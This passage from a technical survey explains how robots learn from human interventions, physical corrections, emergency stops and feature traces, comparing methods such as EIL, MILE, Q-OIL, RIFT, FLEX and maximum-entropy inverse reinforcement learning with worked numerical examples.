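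The supervisor had trained to intervene at a consistent level of danger. In a separate racing simulation, the expert was a neural network that gave very different scores to states that looked alike. EIL and HG-DAgger learned quickly at first and then levelled off, because some bad states were labelled as good and vice versa. Spencer and colleagues think a novice human would have a similar effect.

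### Predicting when someone will step in

EIL treats the decision to intervene as a sharp boundary, whereas *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) treats it as probabilistic. For example, if a robot arm is moving quickly towards a jar at the edge of a counter, people are more likely to intervene if the jar is glass than if it is plastic, because more is at stake. They have to decide before the arm acts, so they base the decision on what they expect it to do.

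Let Q(x, a) be the long-run reward from taking action a in state x, so that higher is now better. If the person would themselves choose action a, they intervene with probability

P(intervene | x, a) = F(Q(x, a) − E[Q(x, a′)] − c).

The expectation E averages over the actions a′ that the person expects from the robot. F is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at zero. The threshold c represents the effort of intervening, so the probability of intervening is one half when the person's action is better than the expected robot action by exactly c.

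Suppose that the actions in the running example are whole paths, that the person would steer onto the close path, worth 0.4 under θ*, and that c = 1. If they expect the robot to follow the planned path, worth 0.1, they intervene with probability F(0.4 − 0.1 − 1) = F(−0.7), about 24 per cent. If they expect it to follow the intended path, worth 0.3, the probability is F(0.4 − 0.3 − 1) = F(−0.9), about 18 per cent. If every weight were ten times as large and c were still 1, the probabilities would be 98 and 50 per cent. A designer who knew c could therefore estimate the overall size of the weights from how often the person intervenes, but not from which path they choose.

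MILE makes no use of this possibility, because it removes the reward from the formula. It assumes that the person chooses actions Boltzmann-rationally with β = 1, so if π(a | x) is the probability that they choose a,

ln π(a | x) − ln π(a′ | x) = Q(x, a) − Q(x, a′).

Korkmaz and Bıyık replace the right side with the left and train two neural networks. One represents the person's policy, and the other represents what the person expects the robot to do. The training loss is lower when the networks correctly predict whether the person intervened at each time step and, if so, what action they took. Steps without an intervention therefore also change the policy. After training, the robot uses the first network as its own policy and discards the second.

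In simulation, MILE matched or beat five other methods on four tasks, but the simulated humans intervened according to MILE's own formula, which gave it an advantage. The real-robot test avoided this problem because a person made the corrections, using a game controller to guide an arm that had to push an octagonal block through a tight hole. After four rounds with three corrected attempts each, the arm succeeded 80 per cent of the time, while the methods based on imitation hardly improved.

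Ten other people then corrected the same robot, intervening about 30 to 40 per cent of the time. MILE predicted their interventions better than both a rule that always predicted no intervention and a neural network trained directly to classify them. Korkmaz and Bıyık point out that their model uses only the current state, though someone might wait to see whether the robot recovers by itself. It also assumes that people's expectations of the robot are accurate.

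### People respond to stalled progress

*Q-OIL* analyzes human interventions and suggests that looking at only the current state leaves out something important. Eight supervisors produced 24 training runs on three simulated manipulation tasks, with about 200,000 recorded steps. The researchers trained a reference policy for each task and used it to estimate the value V*(x) of each state, roughly how promising the state is for completing the task.

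People intervened when the robot had made no recent progress, meaning that value had stopped rising or had begun to fall over the preceding steps. Relative to the best available action, the robot's action was worth almost the same whether or not someone intervened, which suggests that people weren't reacting to bad actions as they happened. For example, a gripper that hovers beside a peg makes no obvious mistake at any one instant, but the person eventually intervenes.

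The researchers turned this into a simple model, with a high probability of intervention when

V*(x_t) − V*(x_{t−k}) < δ

and a low one otherwise. Here k is the number of steps over which the person judges progress, and δ is how much progress they expect. To check the model, they used it to simulate supervisors for six learning algorithms and ranked the algorithms by final success. The ranking matched the one from real supervisors exactly, whereas a model based on bad individual actions and a random model did less well. The agreement is encouraging, though the real ranking rests on four people and two tasks, and the researchers had fitted k and δ to human data.

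The finding also concerns failures to make progress towards completing the task, which is what V* measures. A robot that carries a mug steadily to the table at the wrong height still makes good progress by that measure. The supervisors were helping robots that couldn't yet do their jobs, so the timing of their interventions may be weak evidence of when people correct a competent robot whose style they dislike.

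The corrections were worse, by the reference policy's values, than both that policy's own actions and human demonstrations. They also often followed a different strategy from the one the robot eventually learned, such as gripping an object from the left instead of the right, though both strategies could work. It would be a mistake for a learner to treat such a correction as a judgement against the robot's approach, since the supervisor could not see the robot's whole policy and may have just done the task their own way.

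### Which motions prompt a correction

Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, studied physical corrections on a much larger scale. In their study, 120 people each supervised a robot arm through 64 attempts to put blocks into holes of matching shape and colour. The dataset contains 7,435 attempts and 3,585 corrections. The researchers told participants that the robot was learning and that a bonus depended on its success, but the robot followed prepared paths, some of which led to the wrong hole.

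They described each path by seven features that vary over time:

- how closely the arm's velocity matched a smooth reference motion to the goal;
- its distance from the next position on that reference motion;
- how directly it was heading for the goal;
- how consistent its velocity was from one moment to the next;
- legibility, or how clearly the motion indicated its goal;
- its remaining distance to the goal;
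- the efficiency of the path, as in a Boltzmann-rational model.

A transformer, a neural network designed for sequences, used these features to estimate the probability that a correction would have begun by each time step. It predicted interventions better than the same kind of network given only the efficiency feature, which fits the idea that people respond to more than lost reward. Removing any one feature made only a modest difference, and removing distance to the goal improved most of the predictions.

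Wang and colleagues conclude that people's decisions depend on the history of the motion as well as the current state. But both networks in their study received the full history, so comparing them tests whether the extra features help, not whether the history does. *Q-OIL* provides better evidence for the conclusion.

The researchers then reversed the prediction. If the robot knows how likely a correction at time t would be under each possible goal g, it can use Bayes' rule to estimate the goal from the time of the correction:

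P(g | t, ξ_R) ∝ P(t | g, ξ_R),

with all goals equally likely beforehand. In the running example, someone who wants the mug low will probably push early if the planned path starts high, and someone who only wants it away from the laptop will probably wait until it gets near the laptop. The same downward-and-sideways push could then mean different things at different times.

Wang and colleagues combined timing with where the person grasped the gripper and which way it first moved. For corrections that began in the first 90 per cent of the path, the combination estimated the goal better than timing alone or position and direction alone, and it did so before the person had finished the correction. When the researchers included corrections from the final 10 per cent, the combination did worse than position and direction alone. By then people were grasping the gripper close to the correct hole,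 so position already indicated the goal.

Timing also did not improve the estimate of the block's exact target position once the researchers used the point where participants released the gripper. That point was usually very close to the target, so timing could add little. The result might differ in a task where the end of the correction reveals less about its purpose. Wang and colleagues have not yet used their predictor in a robot that replans while someone is correcting it.

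### Competent robots get earlier corrections

The group had already used the same data to study another question in a 2025 paper, *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, people tended to intervene earlier when the robot seemed more competent, and sometimes made unnecessary corrections.

This complicates every method that infers a fixed standard from timing. EIL assumes that the good-enough set stays the same while the robot improves. If people become quicker to step in as the robot gets better, actions they allowed last week may count as bad this week, and the stored constraints will contradict one another. In MILE, interventions should become rarer as the robot improves, because the person's action has less of an advantage over the robot's. To fit the 2025 finding, either c would have to fall or people would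 have to expect the robot to act worse than it was about to. The push rule avoids this problem, although an unnecessary push still changes the weights.

### What emergency stops can determine

A stop conveys only its timing, so it shows how much a robot can learn from timing alone. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) works out what a robot can learn if its only aim is to avoid being stopped.

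They describe a policy by its occupancy d(x, a), the share of its time that the robot spends taking action a in state x, with later moments counting for less. If the person stops the robot with probability s(x, a), the policy's intervention rate is

I(d) = Σ d(x, a) s(x, a).

The occupancies of all possible policies form a polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces. The intervention rate is linear in the occupancy d, so the occupancies that minimise it form a face of the polytope, which may be a single corner or something much larger.

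If the person stops the robot whenever it departs from the best action, and each state has only one best action, the face shrinks to one point and avoiding stops means doing the task perfectly. If the person stops it only for one dangerous act, the face contains nearly every policy that omits that act. Pronovost and colleagues measure how informative the stops are by the largest difference in true reward between two policies on the face. If a person stops the mug robot only when it carries the mug too high, the face still includes the intended path, the close path, and the policy of never picking up the mug.

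This is consistent with Spencer and colleagues' stop-button theorem, which concerns staying in the good-enough set. The geometry shows that a robot can stay in that set without being useful.

RLIF illustrates the problem. It penalises the onset of an intervention and favours varied actions to encourage exploration. Pronovost and colleagues prove that, as its preference for varied actions weakens, RLIF behaves as if the task reward were zero everywhere on the face, provided that some policy avoids all interventions. In their lunar-lander simulation, the supervisor stopped any craft that descended too fast near the ground, and RLIF learned to stay away from the ground, so it never landed.

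Their alternative, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), starts from an existing policy π₀ and penalises both stops and departures from π₀. Among the policies that avoid stops, it prefers those whose actions are likely under π₀, which amounts to using ln π₀(a | x) as the missing reward. The exact solution never has a higher intervention rate than π₀, and its rate is lower unless π₀ was already on the face. The lander touched down successfully.

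That guarantee covers interventions, not task success, which depends on whether π₀ contains useful information about the task. A prior policy built from the stops alone landed nearly half the time, and RIFT hardly changed that. In the other simulations, RIFT usually outperformed RLIF, especially when stops were uninformative, and it handled late reactions by the simulated supervisor better. No people took part, so it remains unclear how informative human stops are.

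### Using the moment without copying the correction

If people intervene at sensible times but then act imperfectly, a robot might do well to trust the timing more than the action. *Q-OIL* and *When, Where, and What to Correct* both take roughly this approach, and both rely on a separate task reward to evaluate the result.

*Q-OIL* adds a bonus to the reward for every step under human control, so the robot is more likely to try similar actions itself. Ordinary value learning would pass this bonus back to earlier states, and the robot would assign higher value to the mistakes that made the person intervene. *Q-OIL* therefore keeps two value estimates. One learns from the task reward alone and supplies all predictions of future reward, while the other adds the bonus to the immediate reward and guides the policy. This confines the bonus to the corrected steps, and the bonus has less influence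 as interventions become rarer.

On three tasks with a real arm, *Q-OIL* reached success rates 10 to 50 per cent higher than the alternatives with almost 30 per cent less human effort, though one person supplied all the interventions. The researchers also used it to improve a pretrained two-armed robot. The robot then put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 50 per cent of 30 attempts, compared with none for the best alternative, and completed a pouring task in 70 per cent of ten attempts, compared with 30 per cent.

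*When, Where, and What to Correct* describes Adaptive Residual Correction (ARC), which uses the five states before each human correction to learn when to adjust an existing policy. It excludes states during the correction because the person has already changed them, and the robot will not encounter them when it runs unsupervised. In ten unsupervised runs, a detector trained on the earlier states activated every time, while one trained on states during corrections never activated. On a marker-insertion task, however, the detector trained on earlier states identified only 17 of 36 held-out corrections.

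Across three precision tasks, ARC succeeded in 27 of 36 trials, compared with 12 for the unadjusted policy. A robot that used the same detector but imitated the human corrections did no better than the unadjusted policy, succeeding in 11. ARC also had two rounds of practice with the task reward and fewer directions of movement to explore, and it is unclear from this comparison how much each contributed.

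### Rewards, values and policies

None of these methods estimates the person's reward weights θ*. EIL comes closest when its score is a weighted sum of features, but it uses the score only to separate acceptable actions from unacceptable ones and to choose the action with the lowest score. The score need not equal the immediate reward plus the value of what follows, as a true value function would.

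| Method | What it learns | Task reward from the designer? |
|---|---|---|
| EIL (Spencer and colleagues) | A score for each action, which determines the policy | No |
| MILE (Korkmaz and Bıyık) | A policy | No |
| Correction timing (Wang and colleagues) | The probability of each goal | No |
| RLIF and RIFT (Pronovost and colleagues) | A policy, with values for avoiding interventions | No |
| *Q-OIL* | A policy, with values for the task reward and bonus | Yes |
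| ARC (*When, Where, and What to Correct*) | Adjustments to a policy, with values for the task reward | Yes |

The values in the last three rows are tools for training a policy, not estimates of what the person wanted.

Most current work on large robot policies also skips estimating the person's reward. Many of these policies are vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements. They lack the list of features and the trajectory optimiser that the push rule needs, whereas imitation can reuse the training procedure that produced the policy. Work on smaller systems also presents avoiding hand-written rewards as an advantage. In *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025) train mobile robots from live interventions and demonstrations, without a reward or pretraining.

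Another option is to train a neural network to judge progress from images and use its output as a reward. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Graph-Reweighted Behavior Cloning with Human Interventions for Precise Robotic Manipulation* that these models often need people to label progress or compare trajectories, and that they become unreliable on precise tasks they were not trained on. In their tests, four learned progress models each identified between 1 and 14 of 30 failed attempts. Their own measure identified all 30, but it could use earlier failures, which most of the other models were not built to do.

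That measure comes from a graph of recorded states, which links states that look alike in different attempts. A search of the graph finds the fewest steps from each state to success. The robot then imitates stretches of action that reduce this number and ignores those that don't, including unhelpful stretches of human correction. After a few rounds of training it reached 91 per cent success. The step count is also a value estimate, but it comes from a search and only needs people to judge whether each attempt succeeded. The records include the time of every intervention, but the weighting does not use it, so a person's decision to step in does not affect the weight given to the action that prompted it.

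## Corrections the robot's features cannot explain

Methods that estimate reward weights assume that the robot's feature list already contains whatever the person cares about, but no designer can guarantee that for a stranger's kitchen. Suppose the robot in the running example still has only two features, closeness to the table and closeness to the person, and its path crosses a laptop. The person pushes the mug sideways along the table to avoid the laptop, and also presses it down slightly. Without a laptop feature, the robot's features capture only the slight drop. With ΔΦ = (0.1, 0) and α = 0.5, the push rule changes the weights from (0, 0) to (0.05, 0), so the robot attributes the push to a preference for keeping the mug close to the table.

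The robot then replans, but nothing in its objective discourages passing over the laptop, so it may well do so again, slightly lower. Ten such pushes would raise the table weight to 0.5, the true weight for someone who really wants the mug kept low. The convergence results don't apply because no pair of weights on these two features ranks the paths as the person does. Updating one feature at a time doesn't help either, since closeness to the table is still the feature that changed most.

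Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, describe the same failure when a person pushes the arm away from her body. The robot has no feature for distance from people, so it learns to move closer to the table. They point out that keeping a probability distribution over the weights would not prevent this. Such a learner only compares its candidate rewards with one another and does not check whether any of them is right.

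### Wasted effort as a warning sign

Pushing a mug hard sideways is a very inefficient way to lower it, since a person who wanted it lower would have pushed it down. Bobu and colleagues use this inefficiency to detect that the robot's features are missing something.

Ideally, the robot would keep a joint belief over the weights θ and the rationality coefficient β. If some θ explained the push well, the belief would move towards that θ and a high β. If none did, a low β would fit best whatever θ was, and the robot's belief about θ would stay close to its prior. Doubling θ and halving β gives the same predictions, so values of β can be compared only if every candidate θ has the same norm. Updating this joint belief is too slow to do while someone is pushing the arm.

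The faster version assumes that the person first decides what feature values they want and then looks for the gentlest push that achieves them. Let u_H be the actual push and u_H* the gentlest push with the same effect on the robot's features. Both earn the same reward under any θ, so the weights drop out of the comparison. The likelihood of the push is then proportional to

β^(k/2) · exp(−β(‖u_H‖² − ‖u_H*‖²)),

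where k is the number of dimensions of the push. It peaks at

β̂ = k / (2(‖u_H‖² − ‖u_H*‖²)).

The estimate β̂ is lower when the person wasted more effort. People often change several features by accident, so the robot calculates β̂ separately for each feature.

To interpret β̂, the researchers recorded pushes whose purpose they knew and fitted one distribution of β̂ to pushes that the robot's features could explain and another to pushes they could not. Bayes' rule then gives p, the probability that the features explain a new push. The update becomes

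θ̂ ← θ̂ + αqΔΦ, with q = p·exp(θ̂′·ΔΦ) / [p·exp(θ̂′·ΔΦ) + (1 − p)·c·exp(−ν‖ΔΦ‖²)].

Here θ̂′ is the updated estimate, which appears on both sides of the equation, so the robot has to solve for it numerically. The second term in the denominator models an unexplained push as random noise around the current feature counts. The designer chooses ν, which sets how narrow the noise distribution is, and c is that distribution's normalising constant. When p is 1, q is also 1 and the update is the ordinary push rule, and when p is 0 the weights don't change.

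In this numerical example, forces are in units of 10 newtons, with components down, towards the person and along the table, in that order. Each unit of downward force is assumed to raise closeness to the table by 0.2. The lowering push from the running example is (2, 0.5, 0), and the laptop push is (0.5, 0, 2). The probabilities below are invented, and ν = π makes c equal to 1.

| For the feature "closeness to the table" | Lowering push | Laptop push |
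|---|---|---|
| Gentlest push with the same effect | (2, 0, 0) | (0.5, 0, 0) |
| Wasted effort, ‖u_H‖² − ‖u_H*‖² | 0.25 | 4 |
| β̂ | 6 | 0.375 |
| Probability p that the feature explains it | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Weight change under the push rule | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Weight change with confidence weighting | about 0.19 | about 0.005 |

The two pushes are equally hard, but the robot learns almost fully from one and almost nothing from the other. The same calculation discounts the accidental drift in the lowering push. The gentlest push with the same effect on closeness to the person is (0, 0.5, 0), so β̂ is again 0.375.

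However, the formula can also make the robot discount changes that a person intended. Someone who deliberately moves the mug down and towards themselves with equal force, (2, 2, 0), also gets 0.375 for both features. Doubling the lowering push leaves its direction unchanged but cuts β̂ from 6 to 1.5, which makes a heavy-handed person look less rational than a gentle one with the same aim.

### Testing the confidence estimate

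Bobu and colleagues calibrated the method by asking twelve people to each correct a JACO2 arm carrying a cup, changing the cup's distance from the table, its distance from the person or its orientation. The robot did not learn during these trials. The researchers then recalculated β̂ with different features removed from the robot's list, so that the same push could count as explained or unexplained.

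Pushes that the robot's features could explain had significantly higher β̂ than those they could not (F(1,521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017). The β̂ values for unexplained pushes clustered near zero, but these pushes still changed the remaining features noticeably, and the ordinary push rule would have learned from those changes. The values for explained pushes varied widely because some people corrected a known feature inefficiently.

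Twelve other people, ten with technical backgrounds, then used the ordinary and confidence-weighted rules without knowing how either worked. In two tasks, the robot carried the cup too high, and in two others it held the cup at the wrong angle. In each pair, the robot had the relevant feature in only one task. As in the earlier Berkeley studies, participants saw the desired path beforehand.

| Measure | Feature missing | Feature present |
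|---|---|---|
| Regret, as the gap between ideal and actual feature counts | Lower with confidence weighting (p = 0.001) | No significant difference (p = 0.9991) |
| Total distance the weights moved | Shorter with confidence weighting (p = 0.0025) | No significant difference (p = 0.1584) |

Participants also reported less unintended learning with confidence weighting. (The paper states p = 0.0046, but its F(1,7) = 9.15 corresponds to p of about 0.02, which is still below 0.05.) They did not rate the two robots significantly differently on completing the task or understanding what they wanted. This is unsurprising, since a robot that ignores a push about the cup's angle avoids learning the wrong thing but does not learn the right angle, so it still holds the cup incorrectly.

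The method also needs labelled pushes for every feature, and the designer has to set ν carefully. If ν is very small or very large, the noise term vanishes and the robot goes back to learning fully from every correction. Bobu and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that they could not yet automate this calibration.

### A clumsy person or a missing feature

Suppose someone standing awkwardly at the side of the table wants the mug lower and pushes with the same force, (0.5, 0, 2), as the person protecting the laptop. The estimate is 0.375 for both people. Low confidence means that the push was a poor way to change the features on the list, but it isn't enough by itself to determine whether the person was clumsy or the list was incomplete. The assumption that people choose pushes Boltzmann-rationally could also be wrong, and Bobu and colleagues say that their method can't distinguish a missing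 feature from a bad model of the person.

Their 2020 journal article contains examples of errors in both directions. Twelve people guided the arm through full demonstrations, and the robot calculated its joint belief over θ and β offline. It compared 19 weightings of three features: efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. When the researchers asked for paths that avoided the laptop, ten of the twelve demonstrations led the robot to the right weights with high confidence. Distance from the person's body was not one of the features, and when the researchers asked for paths that kept the cup away from the body, the robot had low confidence in every weighting.

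From another starting position, however, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop. The robot then inferred with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. A missing feature can go unnoticed when a known feature happens to change with it.

The opposite error occurred when people demonstrated keeping the cup near the table. The feature summed the cup's distance from the table over the whole path, so the best path drops to the table immediately and stays there, but most people lowered the cup gradually. Their demonstrations therefore looked inefficient even though the robot had the right feature, and the robot needed all twelve demonstrations together to identify the weights clearly.

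More data can help with both errors, because features that coincide in one situation can differ in another. Repeated pushes in the same situation help less, because someone who habitually drags the mug to one side wastes effort in the same direction every time, just as someone pushing away from the laptop does. Bobu and colleagues expect detection to become harder as the robot's reward model becomes more flexible, since a flexible model can fit nearly any single push.

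Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot with low confidence might stop and ask when it is working jointly with a person, or ignore the input and carry on when it is only receiving occasional corrections. A person who intervenes to protect a laptop would presumably rather be asked than ignored.

### Teaching the missing feature by hand

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), the robot stops updating its weights and asks the person for feature traces when β̂ falls below a threshold. A feature trace is a movement from a place where the missing feature is strong to a place where it is weak. To teach closeness to the laptop, the person puts the gripper above the laptop and moves it away until the distance seems comfortable, then repeats this from other heights and in other directions.

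A small neural network learns a function φ(s) that assigns each state s a feature value between 0 and 1. Its training uses the Bradley–Terry formula, but the comparison is between feature values instead of rewards:

P(φ(s) > φ(s′)) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′))).

Every state on a trace should have a higher value than the states after it, so one trace provides many comparisons. The network also learns that all starting points should have roughly equal values, as should all end points. Ten traces of 39 states each provide 7,410 ordered pairs and 90 pairs whose values should be roughly equal.

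The robot adds the learned feature to its list with a weight of zero, then updates its weights using the push that its existing features could not explain. In the running example, suppose the laptop push changes the three features by (0.1, 0, −0.6), where the last entry is closeness to the laptop. The implementation uses the one-feature-at-a-time rule, so the new weights are (0, 0, −0.3). The robot then plans around the laptop without learning anything false about the table.

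Bobu and colleagues first taught six features themselves to a real JACO arm. The learned features generally matched the intended ones over 10,000 test positions, many of them far from the traces, and the error fell as the number of traces grew. The exception was a feature that penalised passing between two objects, for which the network learned only the general shape. When trained on positions and orientations together, the network also picked up accidental correlations between them. The researchers therefore gave it only one or the other, so someone still had to know whether the missing feature concerned position or orientation.

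On three tasks, a reward learned from traces and a push was closer to the true reward than a neural-network reward learned from whole demonstrations (F(1,595) = 335.5, p < 0.0001), although the demonstrations contained more states. A demonstration has to show both what matters and how to trade it off. It also contains little information about places that a good path never visits, whereas people deliberately start traces in those places.

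Twelve people with technical backgrounds then taught three features in a simulator, because the pandemic prevented work with the real arm. They gave ten traces for each feature by dragging the simulated robot with a cursor. Their features were far better than untrained ones (p < 0.0001) and not significantly worse than those taught by experts (p = 0.0964), though twelve people may be too few to detect a moderate difference.

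The researchers described and displayed the features in advance, so participants did not have to use their own dissatisfaction to work out what was missing. Experts also supplied the pushes that set the weights, so no participant went through the whole sequence of pushing the robot, triggering its request, teaching a feature and seeing a new path. That sequence could also fail at the first step, because a clumsy push meant to correct a known feature would make the robot request a feature that does not exist.

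Asking a person for a feature trace also interrupts the task, and a trace for a laptop feature has to begin with the gripper over the laptop. Ngui and colleagues collect their traces in extended reality partly because a virtual robot can't damage anything. Some preferences may not be teachable this way at all. Bobu and colleagues mention comfort, which people might not know how to demonstrate, and constraints that switch on abruptly.

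### Naming the feature in words

A sentence such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" names the missing feature directly, so the robot doesn't have to infer it from wasted effort. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes FLEX, a system from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and New York University that uses a language model to edit the robot's feature list after each correction. It makes up to three kinds of edit, in a fixed order:

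- add: the language model judges whether the current features cover the correction and, if not, names a new feature and writes the code to compute it;
- generalise: it infers the purpose behind the correction and broadens features to match, for example from laptops to all electronic devices;
- mask: it checks each feature in turn and removes those that are irrelevant.

FLEX uses the person's sentence only to decide which features matter. It learns their weights from demonstrations, using a Boltzmann-rational model with β fixed at 1, so "Stay *even further* away from the laptop" has no effect on the laptop's weight. The person also comments after watching a whole trajectory, so the robot learns between attempts rather than during them.

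The researchers first tested FLEX in seven navigation scenarios on a nine-by-nine grid, where the robot had to avoid hazards such as a stove and a kettle and ignore distractions such as a fridge. Each scenario required a different combination of edits. The scores below run from 0 for the worst possible path to 1 for the best.

| Edits needed | FLEX | Only adds features | Only masks a long list | One free-form query |
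|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Generalise | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Mask | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Add and generalise | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Add and mask | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.99 |
| Mask and generalise | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| All three | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 |

The researchers built the scenarios from FLEX's own three operations, which partly explains its advantage over methods with only one. The free-form query is a more interesting comparison because it used the same language model (GPT-4o) and could in principle make any edit. Its scores varied widely, which suggests that splitting the task into steps helps. In separate trials, the add step was wrong 8.6 per cent of the time, the generalise step 5.7 per cent and the mask step 3.8 per cent. If those errors were independent, about one correction in six would involve at least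 one wrong edit.

The arm simulations covered three tasks: carrying coffee past electronics, a lit candle past flammable objects and a bowling ball past fragile ones. Each task had five stages, with different objects in each. In the coffee task, the person mistakenly told the robot to go near a bowl, then told it to protect the laptop, and then told it to ignore the bowl. In the fourth stage, a phone lay beside the laptop, and the robot avoided both, although it had no feature for phones. The missing feature became apparent only when the laptop was gone and the robot carried coffee over the phone.

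FLEX learned the intended reward after one or two corrections and kept its scores high in all five stages. The alternatives got worse as they accumulated irrelevant or overly specific features. The phone example also shows why a robot's good behavior is weak evidence that its feature list is complete.

Twelve people, five of them new to robots, then typed their own corrections while watching a simulated arm. The robot's reward changed after each correction, which closed the loop between person and robot. The study used simulation because some of the alternative methods moved the physical arm erratically. Participants gave FLEX higher ratings for task performance (p = 0.035), understanding their intent (p = 0.006) and avoiding unintended changes (p = 0.047) than they gave the method that only adds features. FLEX's advantage over the masking method was significant only for understanding intent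 (p = 0.031). FLEX also had the highest average ratings for ease of use and collaboration, but those differences were not significant.

In an offline check, the researchers combined the participants' sentences with expert demonstrations on a real Franka arm, and FLEX again learned the intended reward by the end of the sequence. All these tests used preferences that most people share. FLEX relies on the language model's common sense, so its developers expect it to do worse with personal or counterintuitive preferences. For example, if someone cares only about the laptop, the robot may also take long detours around every calculator.

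A correction can also convey how much to change without conveying what to change. In *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) turned one sentence per task into a short adjustment to the movements of a vision-language-action model, without changing the model. The adjustment could make the arm reach further or lower but not redirect it to another object. On a real arm whose base they had moved, it raised success at picking up and placing familiar objects from 10 out of 30 to 30 out of 30 in each of two conditions. Success on two multi-step tasks stayed at zero. Over 70 per cent of the failing instructions they classified for two such models involved a wrong target or plan, and this type of correction cannot express the right one, however often someone repeats it.

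### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

A person can also teach a missing feature by editing the scene instead of moving the arm, as Ngui and colleagues propose with their system, FERRET. The person can move the laptop or change an object's properties, for instance by replacing a full cup with an empty one. The edits form a trace from a bad scene to an acceptable one, and FERRET learns from it in the same way that Feature Expansive Reward Learning learns from movements of the arm.

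An edit therefore trains a new feature and does not directly update the reward weights. The original network received the robot's state and the positions of the objects. FERRET's relational model instead describes each object by its type, its properties and its position relative to the gripper. Moving the laptop left then changes its relative position in the same way as moving the gripper right, so the robot can learn one feature from both kinds of trace. FERRET also has graph models, which infer the relations between objects instead of relying on hand-built inputs.

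In the simplest test, the robot had to learn to avoid a laptop. All the models learned this from arm movements, though one graph model needed more traces. With scene edits, only the relational model learned a consistent feature. The original network marked small areas directly over the laptop, and the graph models marked too wide an area. The relational model was also the only one to succeed in the cup-and-laptop test described earlier.

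In another test, the robot had to avoid the laptop only when it was carrying an open cup. Half the traces were arm movements with an open cup, and half were "no preference" traces with a closed one. The original network had no information about whether the cup was open, so it learned the same feature for both. FERRET's models learned the distinction, and this time the graph models did best, with almost no error for the closed cup. No single model was best in every test. The researchers also had to specify the objects' properties by hand.

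To get from features to weights, Ngui and colleagues suggest asking the person to stop editing at the exact point where the scene becomes acceptable. That point could show how much longer a path the person would accept for more clearance from the laptop. Ngui and colleagues have not yet tested this.

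## How online updates differ from batch inverse reinforcement learning

Batch inverse reinforcement learning can use the same weighted sum of features as the push rule and change the weights in nearly the same way. Both take the feature counts of something the person did, subtract a second set of counts and move θ̂ along the difference. The push rule subtracts the counts of the path the robot had planned. The two best-known batch methods subtract different counts, which reverses the sign of a weight in the running example.

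### Maximum-entropy IRL

Abbeel and Ng had shown in 2004 that a learner whose behaviour has the same average feature counts as the expert's also earns the same reward, whatever the true weights are. Many different mixtures of paths can share the same averages, though. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the 2008 paper by Ziebart and colleagues, picks the mixture with the highest entropy, which spreads probability over the paths as evenly as the feature counts allow. When actions have predictable results, this gives each path the probability

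P(ξ | θ) = exp(θ·Φ(ξ)) / Z(θ),

where Z(θ) is the sum of the same exponential over all paths. This is Boltzmann-rational choice with β = 1 and every path in the choice set.

To fit θ to a demonstrated path ξ_D, the learner maximises θ·Φ(ξ_D) − log Z(θ). The slope of log Z(θ) is the expected feature count E[Φ], the average over all paths weighted by their probability under θ. Each step is therefore

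θ̂ ← θ̂ + α(Φ(ξ_D) − E[Φ]).

With several demonstrations, their average feature count replaces Φ(ξ_D). The learner repeats the step on the same data until the difference vanishes. In this case, every local maximum of the likelihood is also a global maximum, so the learner can reach an equally good fit from any starting weights.

E[Φ] is the hardest part to compute, because the number of paths grows exponentially with their length. Ziebart and colleagues compute it without listing every path. A backward pass from the possible end states sums the exponentiated rewards of all the ways to continue from each state, which gives the probability of every action. A forward pass then uses those probabilities to calculate the expected number of visits to each state. Both passes cover the whole state space, and the learner must repeat them after every change to the weights.

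They tested the method on taxi routes around Pittsburgh, using GPS records from 25 drivers and a road network with more than 300,000 segments. The reward had 22 features, such as miles of each road type and numbers of left turns. On 7,403 trips not used in training, the model's predicted route shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 75.3 per cent for maximum-margin planning and 72.4 per cent for choosing the fastest route. To speed up training, the researchers considered only a smaller set of reasonably good paths, so even this average did not cover every path a driver could have taken.

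### Maximum-margin planning

Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, look for the smallest weights under which the demonstrated path beats every alternative by a margin:

θ·Φ(ξ_D) ≥ θ·Φ(ξ) + L(ξ) for every path ξ.

The loss L(ξ) measures how far ξ departs from the demonstration, for instance by counting the places it visits that the teacher did not. The demonstration must therefore outscore a very different path by a larger margin than a similar one. Imperfect demonstrations may make it impossible to satisfy all these constraints, so the method allows violations but penalizes them.

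At each step, the learner only needs the path ξ_L with the highest θ̂·Φ(ξ) + L(ξ), which is the path that violates the constraints most or comes closest to violating them. An ordinary planner can find it by treating the loss as extra reward. The update adds α(Φ(ξ_D) − Φ(ξ_L)) to the weights and pulls them slightly towards zero. Ratliff and colleagues used this method to plan routes for outdoor vehicles on aerial maps. From example paths in one region, it learned either to stay on roads or to keep out of sight, and it planned the same kinds of routes in a region it had not trained on.

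Losey and colleagues point out that the push rule is the online version of this update with the loss removed and the correction treated as a new demonstration. Ratliff and colleagues give a regret bound for their online version, but it depends on the larger margins for worse paths. They warn that without these margins the bound would be much weaker and would grow with the size of the domain. The push rule has no margins, so its regret guarantee has to come from the coactive bound instead.

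### One path, three gradients

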